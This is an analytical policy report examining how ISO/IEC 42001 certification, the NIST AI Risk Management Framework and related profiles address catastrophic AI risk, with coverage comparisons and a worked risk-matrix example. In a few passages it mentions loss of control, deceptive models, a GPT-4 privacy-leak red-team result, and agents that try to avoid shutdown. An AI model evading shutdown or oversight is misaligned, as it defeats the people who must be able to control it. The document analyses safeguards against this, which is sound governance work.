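A certification body audits an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to the certification of any management system. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces clauses from both standards as a checklist for certification bodies that apply to it.

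A normal certification runs as follows:

1. **Stage 1.** The auditors study the design of the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and report on whether the organisation is ready.
2. **Stage 2.** They examine whether the system works in practice and whether the organisation follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.
3. **Decision.** People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The organisation must already have corrected any major nonconformity, while for a minor one an accepted plan is enough.
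4. **Follow-up.** The auditors return at least once a calendar year, and a full recertification takes place in the third year.

To keep certification bodies independent, ISO/IEC 42006 bars them from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out those clients' internal audits under another name. It also requires auditors to have at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including one year related to AI, and at least 24 hours of relevant training.

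These qualifications suit an audit of procedures better than an assessment of whether a model could help with a pathogen. But the audit team must know the risks of the client's business sector and be able to trace signs of serious incidents to faults in the management system. It can also bring in technical experts, so a certification body auditing the hypothetical developer could involve a biologist, though the competence rules do not specifically require one.

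ISO/IEC 42006 also limits how narrowly a client can draw the boundary. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". It must also ensure that the client addresses connections to services outside the boundary and includes them in its risk assessment. A good auditor could ask why the hospital assistant is in scope when the model that generates its answers is not. The developer might reply that it treats the model as an outside service and has assessed its effect on the assistant. That assessment could satisfy the rule on connections without covering what other people might do with the model.

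### Why a certificate does not show that a model is safe

According to NABCB, the audit aims to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the necessary controls based on its risk assessment, and whether it has achieved its objectives for the system. All three start from the client's own assessment or aims. An auditor can challenge a poor assessment, but must record any nonconformity against a specific requirement. The auditor could not record one solely because they thought a model was too dangerous to release.

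The audit methods fit these objectives. Auditors must use interviews, observation and document review. They may use other methods, but the rules do not require them to test the model. The client can ask to withhold source code, raw data or other sensitive information, and the certification body must refuse to go ahead if it cannot audit the management system adequately without it. Auditors also work from samples, and they have to tell the client that this makes their conclusions uncertain. A sample is more likely to miss one badly handled decision about one dangerous model than an everyday fault that occurs in many projects.

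The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company may announce that it has a certified management system but may not present its model as certified. Under the rules, the audit is also not a legal compliance audit. A certificate can form part of a separate product certification scheme, which would have to set its own requirements for the product.

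If the evidence suggests an immediate and significant risk, the audit team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body. They may change the audit plan or end the audit. Confidentiality rules prevent the certification body from telling anyone else about the client without written consent, unless a law or a contractual arrangement, such as one with the accreditation body, provides for it. The public might therefore not learn about a serious danger even if the auditors found it.

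A certificate can still provide evidence about catastrophic risk if the organisation has written strong rules for itself. For example, a developer's policy might forbid releasing any model that gives substantial help with pathogens, and name the person who decides. Stage 2 includes checking that the developer follows its own policy, and the auditors return every year, so the developer could lose its certificate for breaking the rule. A developer without such a rule would get an identical-looking certificate from the same audit, so readers can learn little from the certificate unless they know what the management system contains.

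### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had gained accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001. In the announcement, Anthropic describes the scope as "our AI management system". It makes the certificate available through its online Trust Center.

Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 in a help-centre article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface that businesses use to build on Claude. The article links to a separate page for users of consumer products. The certificate may still cover consumer products, since a help page is not the legal statement of scope, but the article shows why the phrase "our AI management system" is too general to settle what the auditors examined.

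Neither description establishes whether the scope includes training new models, their use by Anthropic's own staff, or decisions about release. These activities may matter more for catastrophic risk than the finished products do. Anyone who wants to use the certificate as evidence can check its scope statement for the word "development" and for the activities and sites it names. The certification body must give the scope to anyone who asks, though in exceptional cases it can limit access at the client's request.

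The reader can next ask for the statement of applicability. The certificate has to identify the version the auditors relied on. An organisation must make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves it room to refuse. If Anthropic or any other developer supplies the statement, the reader can check whether the controls include tests for dangerous abilities and a limit on release. Without the statement, the certificate shows that independent auditors found a working management system within a stated boundary, but it contains no test results for any Claude model.

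### The five coverage questions

The table gives the minimum that ISO/IEC 42001 guarantees, because much depends on what each organisation writes into its own system. A developer that commits to the standard under SB 53 takes on only this minimum and must write any stronger commitments itself.

| Coverage question | Point at issue | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training and internal use | They can be in scope, but the organisation draws the boundary |
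| Naming | Mass death or extinction by name | Absent from the clauses on context, leadership and risk |
| Naming | Extreme harm under general words | Included through consequences for "societies" and "foreseeable misuse" |
| Severity | Harm to people outside the organisation | The organisation must assess it |
| Severity | A separate level for catastrophe | The risk clauses do not require one |
| Action | Limits on acceptable risk | The organisation must set risk criteria, at levels of its own choosing |
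| Action | A duty to halt training or withhold a release | None in the risk clauses, and management may accept any residual risk |
| Outside checking | An independent audit | Available through voluntary certification |
| Outside checking | Independent testing of the model | Not required for certification |

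## What the NIST framework and its profiles say about extreme harm

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework recommends that an organisation stop developing and deploying an AI system when catastrophic risks are present. The public description of IEEE 2863 and the risk clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 contain nothing as direct. But the framework is voluntary, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

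NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023, as Congress had instructed it to do in 2020. The framework is for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Part 1 explains how to think about risk. Part 2, called the Core, lists the results an organisation should aim for.

### The four functions

The Core has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

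- **Govern.** Set policies, assign responsibility, train staff, keep an inventory of AI systems and plan how to retire them safely. Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.
- **Map.** Work out what a system is for, where people will use it, whom it could affect, and how likely and how large each effect is.
- **Measure.** Test the system and track its risks, including those that nobody yet knows how to measure well.
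- **Manage.** Decide whether to proceed, put the risks in order of priority, respond to them, and be ready to switch the system off.

Govern applies across the organisation, while the other three usually apply to a particular system.

Each subcategory describes an outcome as already achieved. Map 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." None of them uses "shall" or "should" to instruct the organisation, and NIST tells users they may select only some of the categories. An organisation can therefore claim to use the framework after adopting a small part of it.

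Suppose the hypothetical developer with the biology model adopts all of it. Under Map 5.1, the developer estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, drawing on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or "other data". These sources work well for a wrong laboratory report but are much less helpful for a pandemic started with the model's help, because there are no earlier cases on record and the developer would have to rely on expert judgement.

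The Measure function partly makes up for this. Under it, the developer documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure, and considers other ways to track risks that current techniques assess badly. NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low, so a manager could not use the framework to justify dropping the pathogen risk for lack of data.

Under Manage 1.1, the developer decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. Under Manage 1.3, it plans whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. Under Manage 1.4, it documents the risks that remain for the system's buyers and end users, a group that would not include most victims of a pandemic.

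### Harm to people, organisations and ecosystems

The framework groups its examples of harm into three classes. 6clicks' *Responsible AI in risk management*, a software vendor's summary, describes them as follows:

- Harm to people covers civil liberties, rights, physical or psychological safety, and economic opportunity. It can affect an individual, a group or a whole society.
- Harm to an organisation covers its operations and reputation, security breaches and loss of money.
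- Harm to an ecosystem covers damage to interconnected systems and resources, including the global financial system and supply chains.

"Ecosystem" therefore covers much more than the natural world. A cyberattack that shut down a country's food distribution would count as harm to an ecosystem, and also as harm to people once they went hungry. Human extinction would fit under harm to people, as the largest possible harm to society.

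The framework classifies harms by who or what suffers them and has no levels of severity. NIST defines risk by both the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences, so an organisation has to consider magnitude, but the framework provides no scale for it. Its section on safety gives the most urgent priority to any risk of "serious injury or death", whether one person could die or ten million.

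Some of NIST's advice on which systems to prioritise could also mislead an organisation about extreme harm. NIST suggests that a system may need less attention at first if it interacts only with other computer systems and is trained on data that is not sensitive, such as data from the physical environment. But an AI agent that attacks power grids interacts mainly with computers, and a model that designs proteins may be trained on data that contains no personal information. Both could do far more damage than a recruitment tool trained on personal records. NIST adds that organisations should keep reassessing such systems because they can have "downstream safety or social implications", so a careful reader could later correct a priority that was set too low.

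### When development should stop

In a passage on risk priorities in Part 1, NIST says that where an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". This applies, for example, where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

This recommendation is broad. It covers development, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping a dangerous model in-house. The third example also applies before anyone has been hurt, so the developer with the biology model should not wait for an attack, or even for evidence that someone is planning one.

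It is difficult to decide when a catastrophic risk is "present". If any chance of catastrophe counts, however small, the developer could hardly train any highly capable model, but if only a substantial chance counts, someone has to set the threshold. NIST doesn't define "catastrophic" in this passage or give it a probability, and it says on the previous page that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Where no law or sector guideline sets a limit, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves.

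Two developers could therefore run the same test, get the same result and reach opposite decisions, both in line with the framework. One might treat any substantial help with pathogens as catastrophic and stop. The other might estimate a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, call that tolerable and release the model. A critic would have some basis in the word "reasonable" for objecting to the second decision, but NIST has no procedure for settling the dispute.

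The conditions for starting again are also loose. Risks should first be "sufficiently managed", but the framework lists accepting a risk as one way to respond to it. A company under commercial pressure could revise its tolerance and accept a risk it had called unacceptable. That would be odd, but NIST expects tolerances to change over time.

Readers can also miss the sentence, because the word "catastrophic" does not appear in any of the Core's 72 subcategories, and a compliance team may well work only from those. Under Manage 1.1, an organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed, but the subcategory does not mention the circumstances in which Part 1 recommends stopping.

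The passage is probably most useful to people inside an organisation. An engineer or board member can point out that a US government agency advises halting work in these circumstances, in a document the company claims to follow. Their argument would be stronger if the company had committed to the NIST framework in a contract or in its safety framework under California's SB 53, although people could still dispute whether the passage applied, because it sets no threshold.

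### What outside experts asked for

Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk were lobbying NIST before the framework existed. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), together with some Cambridge researchers, responded to a request about a federal plan for AI standards. Like Cihon, they thought market demand was too weak to produce safety standards for fundamental research. They proposed standards for the process of research and development, such as a checklist for researchers or risk levels with required precautions for each. AI RMF 1.0 covers development but does not have fixed risk levels.

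NIST asked the public for input on the framework in 2021. Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), from three research centres at the University of California, Berkeley, asked NIST to define society-scale risks and to include global catastrophes. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made a more detailed case, listing three possible sources of catastrophe: AI in critical infrastructure, the most advanced general-purpose systems, and deliberate misuse.

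Baum also suggested a formula, risk = probability × consequence, with harm to society counted as part of the consequence. An unlikely event can then rank as a serious risk if its consequences are large enough. He acknowledged that many developers would struggle to estimate either number for rare or novel events. He thought they might do better at judging factors that make a disaster more or less likely, and suggested that NIST research this.

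NIST published the first draft of its framework in 2022. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, NIST had mentioned catastrophic risk in an earlier concept paper, and the institute asked NIST to restore the idea in version 1.0. The institute also wanted guidance on when to stop development, and it wanted NIST itself to declare a class of applications unacceptable. Schuett and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also asked for more emphasis on unlikely events with severe effects.

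The Future of Life Institute listed several ways an assessment can miss a serious risk. An event that is unlikely this year may become likely over a longer period. Many copies of one system may make the same mistake together, which a test of a single copy would not reveal. Other harms may appear only when a larger model gains a new ability. The institute wanted testers to look for these risks separately and in combination.

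*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) drafts guidance for NIST to incorporate. It recommends that organisations look for unintended uses and misuses, include in their risk and impact assessments factors that could lead to catastrophe, and report what they find. It also proposes later supplements on topics that need more time, including general-purpose AI.

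The recommendation to stop was in NIST's second draft by September 2022, when UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) quoted it and urged NIST to keep it. The response, from Barrett, Hendrycks and three Berkeley colleagues, cited a precedent in NIST's cybersecurity guidance, which includes an impact scale with a level for a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society.

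NIST kept the recommendation to stop work but changed the wording. The draft applied to "some cases" where a system presented "the highest risk", while the published version applies to "cases" where the risk is unacceptable, which makes the advice somewhat firmer. But NIST also replaced the draft's condition that risks be "sufficiently mitigated" before work resumes, which implies reducing them, with the less demanding "managed".

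The table compares some of the requests with AI RMF 1.0.

| Request | Made by | Published text | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name catastrophic risk | Baum, Future of Life Institute | Named in Part 1, absent from the Core's subcategories | Partly |
| Count consequences for society | Baum | Harm can affect society and the planet | Yes |
| Make assessments sensitive to unlikely, severe events | Baum | Mentions such risks but gives no special procedure | Partly |
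| Explain when to stop development | Future of Life Institute | Recommends stopping but sets no threshold | Partly |
| Declare some applications unacceptable | Future of Life Institute | No list of applications | No |
| Do not offset risks against benefits | Future of Life Institute | Deployment decisions consider relative risks, costs and benefits | No |
| Put catastrophic-risk factors into assessments | Barrett and colleagues | Map 5.1 covers magnitude, without mentioning catastrophe | Partly |
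| Identify misuse during Map | UC Berkeley | Refers to use "beyond intended use", and names misuse only under security | Partly |
| Plan responses to all identified risks | UC Berkeley | Manage 1.3 covers "high priority" risks | No |
| Show that a system is safe before deployment | UC Berkeley | Measure 2.6 refers to the system "to be deployed" | Yes |

A match does not prove that the comment caused the change. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, and several may have asked for the same thing. The evidence of influence is strongest for small edits. For example, the Berkeley researchers proposed a sentence about how tracking emergent risks would enhance risk management, and almost the same words appear in version 1.0. The evidence is weaker for the recommendation to stop, because that was already in the draft they commented on.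 The earlier requests could have prompted it, but NIST had also raised catastrophic risk in its own concept paper.

In its *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023), the Future of Life Institute welcomed the framework but warned that organisations would need incentives to apply it. It suggested that insurers reward organisations that use the framework, that governments favour them in procurement, and that leading AI conferences require compliance from anyone submitting a paper. The conference requirement could cover research that never becomes a product.

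### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to one kind of system or use. NIST's Generative AI Profile covers models that produce text, images and other content, and it names twelve risks. The table shows the categories from the 2024 draft, as listed in *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024). The list doesn't rank the risks, so the last column is an informal judgement of how each could contribute to mass death.

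| Category in the draft | Subject | Link to mass death |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Direct |
| Confabulation | False output that sounds confident | Possible in critical systems |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Advice or encouragement to cause harm | Possible, though usually on a smaller scale |
| Data Privacy | Exposure of personal information | Remote |
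| Environmental | Energy and other resources that models consume | Slow and indirect |
| Human-AI Configuration | Poor reliance on AI, and deceptive models | Possible if people lose control |
| Information Integrity | Disinformation and doubtful sources | Indirect |
| Information Security | Help with cyberattacks, and theft of models | Direct if an attack hits infrastructure |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected work | Remote |
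| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Abusive images and similar material | Remote, though severe for victims |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Unfair or overly uniform output | Indirect |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Faults in data or components from suppliers | Indirect |

NIST published the final profile in July 2024. It still has twelve categories, although several names changed and the first became "CBRN Information or Capabilities". Adding "or Capabilities" matters because a model can help someone plan an experiment, correct mistakes or design a new substance, as well as repeat facts.

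The final text says that language models could help people without scientific training find and combine information about weapons. But it cites research which found that the models of the time gave little more help than an ordinary search engine, and it adds that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. It treats specialised tools for biological and chemical design as a separate concern, because they may offer abilities that text models lack. The cited studies tested models that are now more than two years old, so their results are poor evidence about current models.

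The profile's suggested actions are more useful than its assessment of the threat. One is to write a test plan and a response policy before developing highly capable models, then check periodically for dangerous CBRN or offensive cyber abilities. Another is to plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. These actions make the general recommendation in Part 1 specific enough for a manager to assign to a team, although the organisation still chooses which result would trigger the halt.

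The profile also covers only risks with an existing evidence base, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* quotes NIST's plan to add risks in later revisions as "empirical evidence indicates" them. This keeps guesses out of a practical document. But for catastrophic risks, waiting for evidence may mean waiting until the harm has happened, unless NIST accepts laboratory tests and near misses as evidence.

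Murray and colleagues, six GovAI researchers writing in their own names, thought the draft covered most relevant areas but proposed six additions. The two that bear closely on catastrophe were loss of control, where people can no longer direct advanced AI systems, and accidents caused by unintended behaviour. The other four were collective failure, persuasion and deception, labour automation, and election interference. None of the six became a separate category in the final profile, although some of its categories overlap with them.

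They also found that the draft mixed different kinds of item. They considered value chain problems, for example, a factor that makes other risks worse. Information Security included both a model's ability to attack other systems and a developer's failure to protect its model from theft. The first is a danger that the model creates and the second is a missing safeguard, so different teams would probably deal with them.

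Murray and colleagues' main practical complaint was that the draft did not prioritise its actions clearly enough. NIST had marked some parts as foundational, but these still contained several hundred actions. They asked NIST to label individual actions "core" or "non-core", because otherwise an organisation could complete dozens of easy actions while leaving out the few that might prevent a disaster.

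They wanted developers to specify which model capabilities would make them pause and what levels of risk they would accept. The draft touched on both in a single action about minimum thresholds for deployment approval, but they thought both deserved more prominence. They also asked for an overall policy on catastrophic risk, with commitments to test models, pause if safeguards are inadequate and verify that the company keeps to the policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, and another 13 companies had recently promised to write them.

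Other requests concerned who makes the decisions. They included a board committee on AI risk that meets at least quarterly, a senior risk officer with no responsibility for products, internal auditors who report to the board, and external checks on the whole risk process. The draft mentioned independent audits only as one example of public feedback. The final profile's test plan and halt plan only partly meet the request for a catastrophic-risk policy, because neither requires anyone to check that the company follows it.

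### The Berkeley profiles

Researchers at Berkeley wrote the supplement on general-purpose AI that Barrett and colleagues had proposed in 2022. Their centre published the first version in November 2023 and has revised it since. The supplement is not a NIST document, so an organisation that adopts NIST's framework does not commit to following the supplement's advice. But it uses NIST's four functions and subcategory numbers, so it is easy to add to an existing programme.

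Its authors write mainly for the developers of large, highly capable models, and they fill in several of the gaps that NIST left:

- For Map 1.5, they advise developers to set thresholds that would rule out unacceptable risks.
- For Map 5.1, they advise checking whether a model could have significant, severe or catastrophic effects.
- For Measure 1.1, they recommend red teaming to find dangerous capabilities, and for Measure 3.2 they advise tracking important risks even when nobody can measure them yet.
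- For Manage 1.1, they recommend an explicit decision on whether to proceed before each major stage of development or deployment.

The advice on Map 1.5 connects the Core to the sentence about stopping. The biology developer would have to write down, before training, what level of help with pathogens is unacceptable, and could then use that threshold when making the decision under Manage 1.1. A developer could still set the threshold too high, but it could not easily claim after a worrying test that the result was acceptable all along.

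A companion profile on agentic AI followed in early 2026. It deals with systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision, often through other software. Testing the model's answers is not enough for these systems, because harm may come from a long series of actions or from several agents working together. The profile therefore gives more attention to what an agent is permitted to do, how its behaviour is monitored and the risk that people lose control of it. It addresses some of what Murray and colleagues found missing from NIST's draft.

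### The five coverage questions

The table covers NIST's own two documents.

| Coverage question | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Is the activity within scope? | Yes, including development and internal use | Yes, for generative AI |
| Is the harm named? | "Catastrophic risks" in Part 1, but not in the Core's subcategories | CBRN weapons by name, but no separate category for loss of control |
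| Can the severity scale register it? | Magnitude counts, but there is no scale | No separate scale |
| Does exceeding a limit oblige the organisation to act or stop? | No obligation. It "should" stop, at a limit it sets itself | No obligation. The profile suggests having a plan to halt |
| Does anyone outside check? | Only if the organisation chooses | Outside review is among the suggestions |

NIST recommends in Measure 1.3 that independent assessors, staff experts who did not build the system, or both take part in regular assessments, so colleagues from another department are enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires an outside auditor. A developer that used both documents would therefore combine NIST's advice on stopping with an independent check of its procedures. But the auditor could hold the developer to NIST's advice only if the developer had written it into its own management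 system.

### The revision and NIST's work on agents

Version 1.0 was still on NIST's website in August 2026, under a notice that "a revised version is in progress". NIST had promised a formal review by 2028. It would number a minor revision 1.1 and change the first number for a major one. Until the new version appears, anyone citing the recommendation to stop should give the version number, because the wording has already changed once.

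The revision could narrow the framework as well as widen it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The passage on catastrophic risk is not on that list, but the instruction shows that political priorities can determine which harms remain in the text.

NIST has also planned a profile for critical infrastructure operators that use AI. In 2021, Baum identified critical infrastructure as one of several possible sources of catastrophe. A profile for a power or water company could be much more specific than the general framework, because the operator knows what would happen if its service failed.

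NIST began separate work on AI agents in 2026, with a request for information on their security in January and a standards initiative in February. Version 1.0 of the framework already covers agents, because its definition of an AI system includes those with "varying levels of autonomy". The most relevant provision for an agent that behaves in ways its developer did not intend is Manage 2.4, which covers mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system. Measure 1.2 adds a regular check that existing controls work, but it does not call for testing whether those mechanisms can shut down an agent that is trying to avoid shutdown.

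## Checking which risks a standard names and how it weighs them

A governance standard can mention mass death and still let an organisation rank it below a minor factory accident. A reader can check for this by comparing the standard with an independent list of AI risks, then scoring a few invented events with the organisation's method.

### Comparing the text with an independent list

The list of risks should come from outside the working group that wrote the standard, because a group's own list contains only the risks it thought of. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a convenient choice. *The AI risk repository* (2024), the paper that introduced it, offers it as a common reference point for people who develop governance frameworks. The database now holds more than 1,700 risks, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*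 (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), but the repository's own taxonomy sorts them into 24 subdomains, which one person can check by hand.

For each subdomain, the reader finds the closest passage in the standard and gives it one of three marks:

- **Named.** The document uses the name of the risk or an obvious synonym.
- **General wording.** A broader phrase such as "harm to society" includes the risk, but an assessor would have to think of it unaided.
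- **Absent.** No phrase covers it.

Copying the relevant phrase next to the mark lets a colleague dispute the choice. If only an abstract is free to read, any risk it doesn't mention should be marked "unknown" rather than "absent".

The MIT list sorts risks by kind, not severity. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" is a single subdomain, so a document about stolen passwords could get the same mark as one about pandemics, and extinction has no entry of its own. The shorter list in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) can make up for this. It covers six risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if the harm is widespread and significant, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the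 global order. The MIT list is better for finding gaps, and Chin's is better for checking whether a standard covers the worst version of a risk it names.

### What coverage studies have found

Researchers have made the same comparison on a large scale, mostly for government documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 684 US federal documents with the 24 subdomains. The sample came from the AGORA archive and included both proposed and enacted texts. All the documents had their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

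The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each document one of three scores for each subdomain. "Minimal" coverage meant a brief mention without specific measures. "Good" coverage meant clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The document had to address the risk itself. A text that set up an oversight committee, for example, did not count as covering governance failure unless it explained how such a committee might fail.

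The table shows the results for seven subdomains. The percentages of the whole sample are calculated from the study's counts.

| Risk subdomain | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
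| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 | 5% |

Mass harm is covered better than one might expect. Far fewer documents mention it than mention security, but those that do are about twice as likely to go into detail. Because the subdomain also includes ordinary cyberattacks, probably fewer than 112 documents deal with mass death. The gaps are clearer for loss of control and concentration of power. Only one document in the sample covers concentration of power well.

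These documents are laws, orders and agency papers from one country, so they don't show what an organisational standard contains. Hung and colleagues also warn that thin coverage in AI documents does not prove that protection is weak, because general laws may apply and AGORA mostly leaves those out. Competition law, for example, could limit a company's power without mentioning AI.

The scoring method can overstate what a document covers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, found that the language models tended to mark coverage where a document merely used the language of governance. This error is especially harmful for someone looking for gaps, because it hides them. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University centre that runs AGORA, describes a pilot in which researchers compared five language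 models with six human reviewers on only six documents before choosing one model for the full archive. A systematic validation is still under way. A reader who uses a language model for a first pass should have it quote the passage behind each mark, and then read the passage.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post by a single author, covers fewer documents but is closer to the subject. It scores 21 prominent instruments, including the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, on how they address 29 risks. The scale runs from 0 for no mention, through 1 for a mention and 2 for specific provisions, to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. With the risks grouped into eight categories, 58 per cent of the instrument-category pairs scored 0 and only 2 per cent scored 3.

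Alignment and control scored highest in that exercise, averaging 1.04, while Hung and colleagues found that few documents mention AI pursuing its own goals. The samples probably explain the difference. The post covers instruments chosen partly for their relevance to the most capable models, and it includes AI companies' own safety policies, which are largely about such dangers. Economic and systemic risks scored lowest, at 0.30, which agrees with the federal study. The post is one person's unreviewed judgement, although the author published the scores and the excerpts behind them.

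Researchers' own lists of AI risks have gaps too. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the frameworks used for the Repository's first edition mentioned 34 per cent of its 23 subdomains on average, and the most complete mentioned 70 per cent. A standard that omits half the subdomains is therefore not unusual, and which ones it omits matters more than how many.

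### Coverage in the three main standards

The next table applies the three marks to IEEE 2863, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST documents, using the provisions described in their respective sections. "Unknown" means that the point can be checked only in the full text. The IEEE column is based only on the abstract and keywords. The NIST column combines AI RMF 1.0 with the Generative AI Profile.

| Risk | IEEE 2863 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST |
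|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Named, as "non-discrimination" | General wording: effects on individuals and groups. By name in the annexes: unknown | Named |
| Privacy | Named | General wording: effects on individuals. By name in the annexes: unknown | Named |
| Security | Named | Named, as a subject of the Annex A controls | Named |
| Mass-casualty misuse | General wording: "safety", "security". By name: unknown | General wording: "foreseeable misuse", "societies" | Named: CBRN weapons in the Profile |
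| Loss of control | General wording: "controllability", "human oversight". By name: unknown | General wording: human oversight | General wording: ways to "disengage, or deactivate" a system |
| Concentration of power | Unknown. "Social balance" might include it | General wording: "societies" | General wording: harm to society |
| Cumulative social harm | General wording: "well-being", "social balance". By name: unknown | General wording: "societies" | Named in part: disinformation and overly uniform output |

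No cell is marked "absent", but this is limited reassurance because a word like "societies" covers every large harm. "Controllability" is more useful because it at least refers to a kind of failure. Concentration of power has the weakest coverage. Two of the documents contain nothing more specific than "society", and the entry for the third is a guess.

It is hard to tell which risks IEEE and NIST cover, partly because they mostly list good qualities instead of dangers. Dhiman lists seven characteristics that NIST expects of trustworthy AI, including reliability, safety, security, explainability, privacy and fairness. Bias and loss of privacy are easy to infer as risks from this list, since each is a familiar failure of one of these qualities. An AI-assisted coup is not an obvious failure of any of them, and a reliable, secure and explainable system might even make one easier.

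Naming a risk doesn't ensure that anyone tests for it properly. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the AI auditing firm Eticas, illustrate this with published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put people's email addresses into the material the model was working with and measured how often it revealed them. It never revealed an address when asked directly. After being shown one example of a model giving away an address, it revealed them in 51 per cent of trials, and after three examples, in 84 per cent. An organisation that ran only the first test could have reported that it had checked for privacy leaks and found none. Asking a biology model a single direct question about pathogens would be an equally poor test.

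### A mass-casualty event that scores lower than a machinery accident

The second check is how the organisation weighs the risks it has named. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST let the organisation choose its own rating scale, and the public description of IEEE 2863 does not mention one, so the reader usually has to test the organisation's own method. This is often a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* describes the traditional version, in which the assessor multiplies the two ratings to get a score.

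Here is an illustrative pair of five-point scales, with invented levels:

| Rating | Expected events per year | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.001 | Minor injury |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Injury that needs hospital treatment |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Permanent disability |
| 4 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 9 deaths |
| 5 | 1 or more | 10 or more deaths |

The organisation treats any risk that scores 8 or more. It considers a machinery accident and a mass-casualty event. The numbers are illustrative.

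| | Machinery accident | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per year | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| Deaths if it happens | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Matrix score | 4 × 4 = 16 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Does the organisation treat it? | Yes | No |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 |

Expected deaths are the average number per year over a very long period. The mass-casualty event has about 167 times as many expected deaths as the accident, but its score is less than a third as high, so the organisation would fit a guard to the machine and do nothing about the mass-casualty risk.

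With these scales, any event in the lowest likelihood class scores at most 1 × 5 = 5, which is below the treatment threshold of 8. Even human extinction would go untreated if it were rated in that class. A reader can check for this fault in any matrix that multiplies likelihood by severity by comparing the product of the lowest likelihood rating and the highest severity rating with the threshold.

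### Why the order comes out backwards

The invented severity scale stops too early, because ten deaths and a million deaths both score 5. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, notes that the highest risks share the top class even when they differ by orders of magnitude. Real scales can stop even sooner. For a study of blood transfusion, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, adapted UK National Health Service criteria that put an incident leading to death in the highest severity class. That makes sense for a hospital, where a single death is very serious, but an AI developer using the same scale could not rate a larger disaster any higher.

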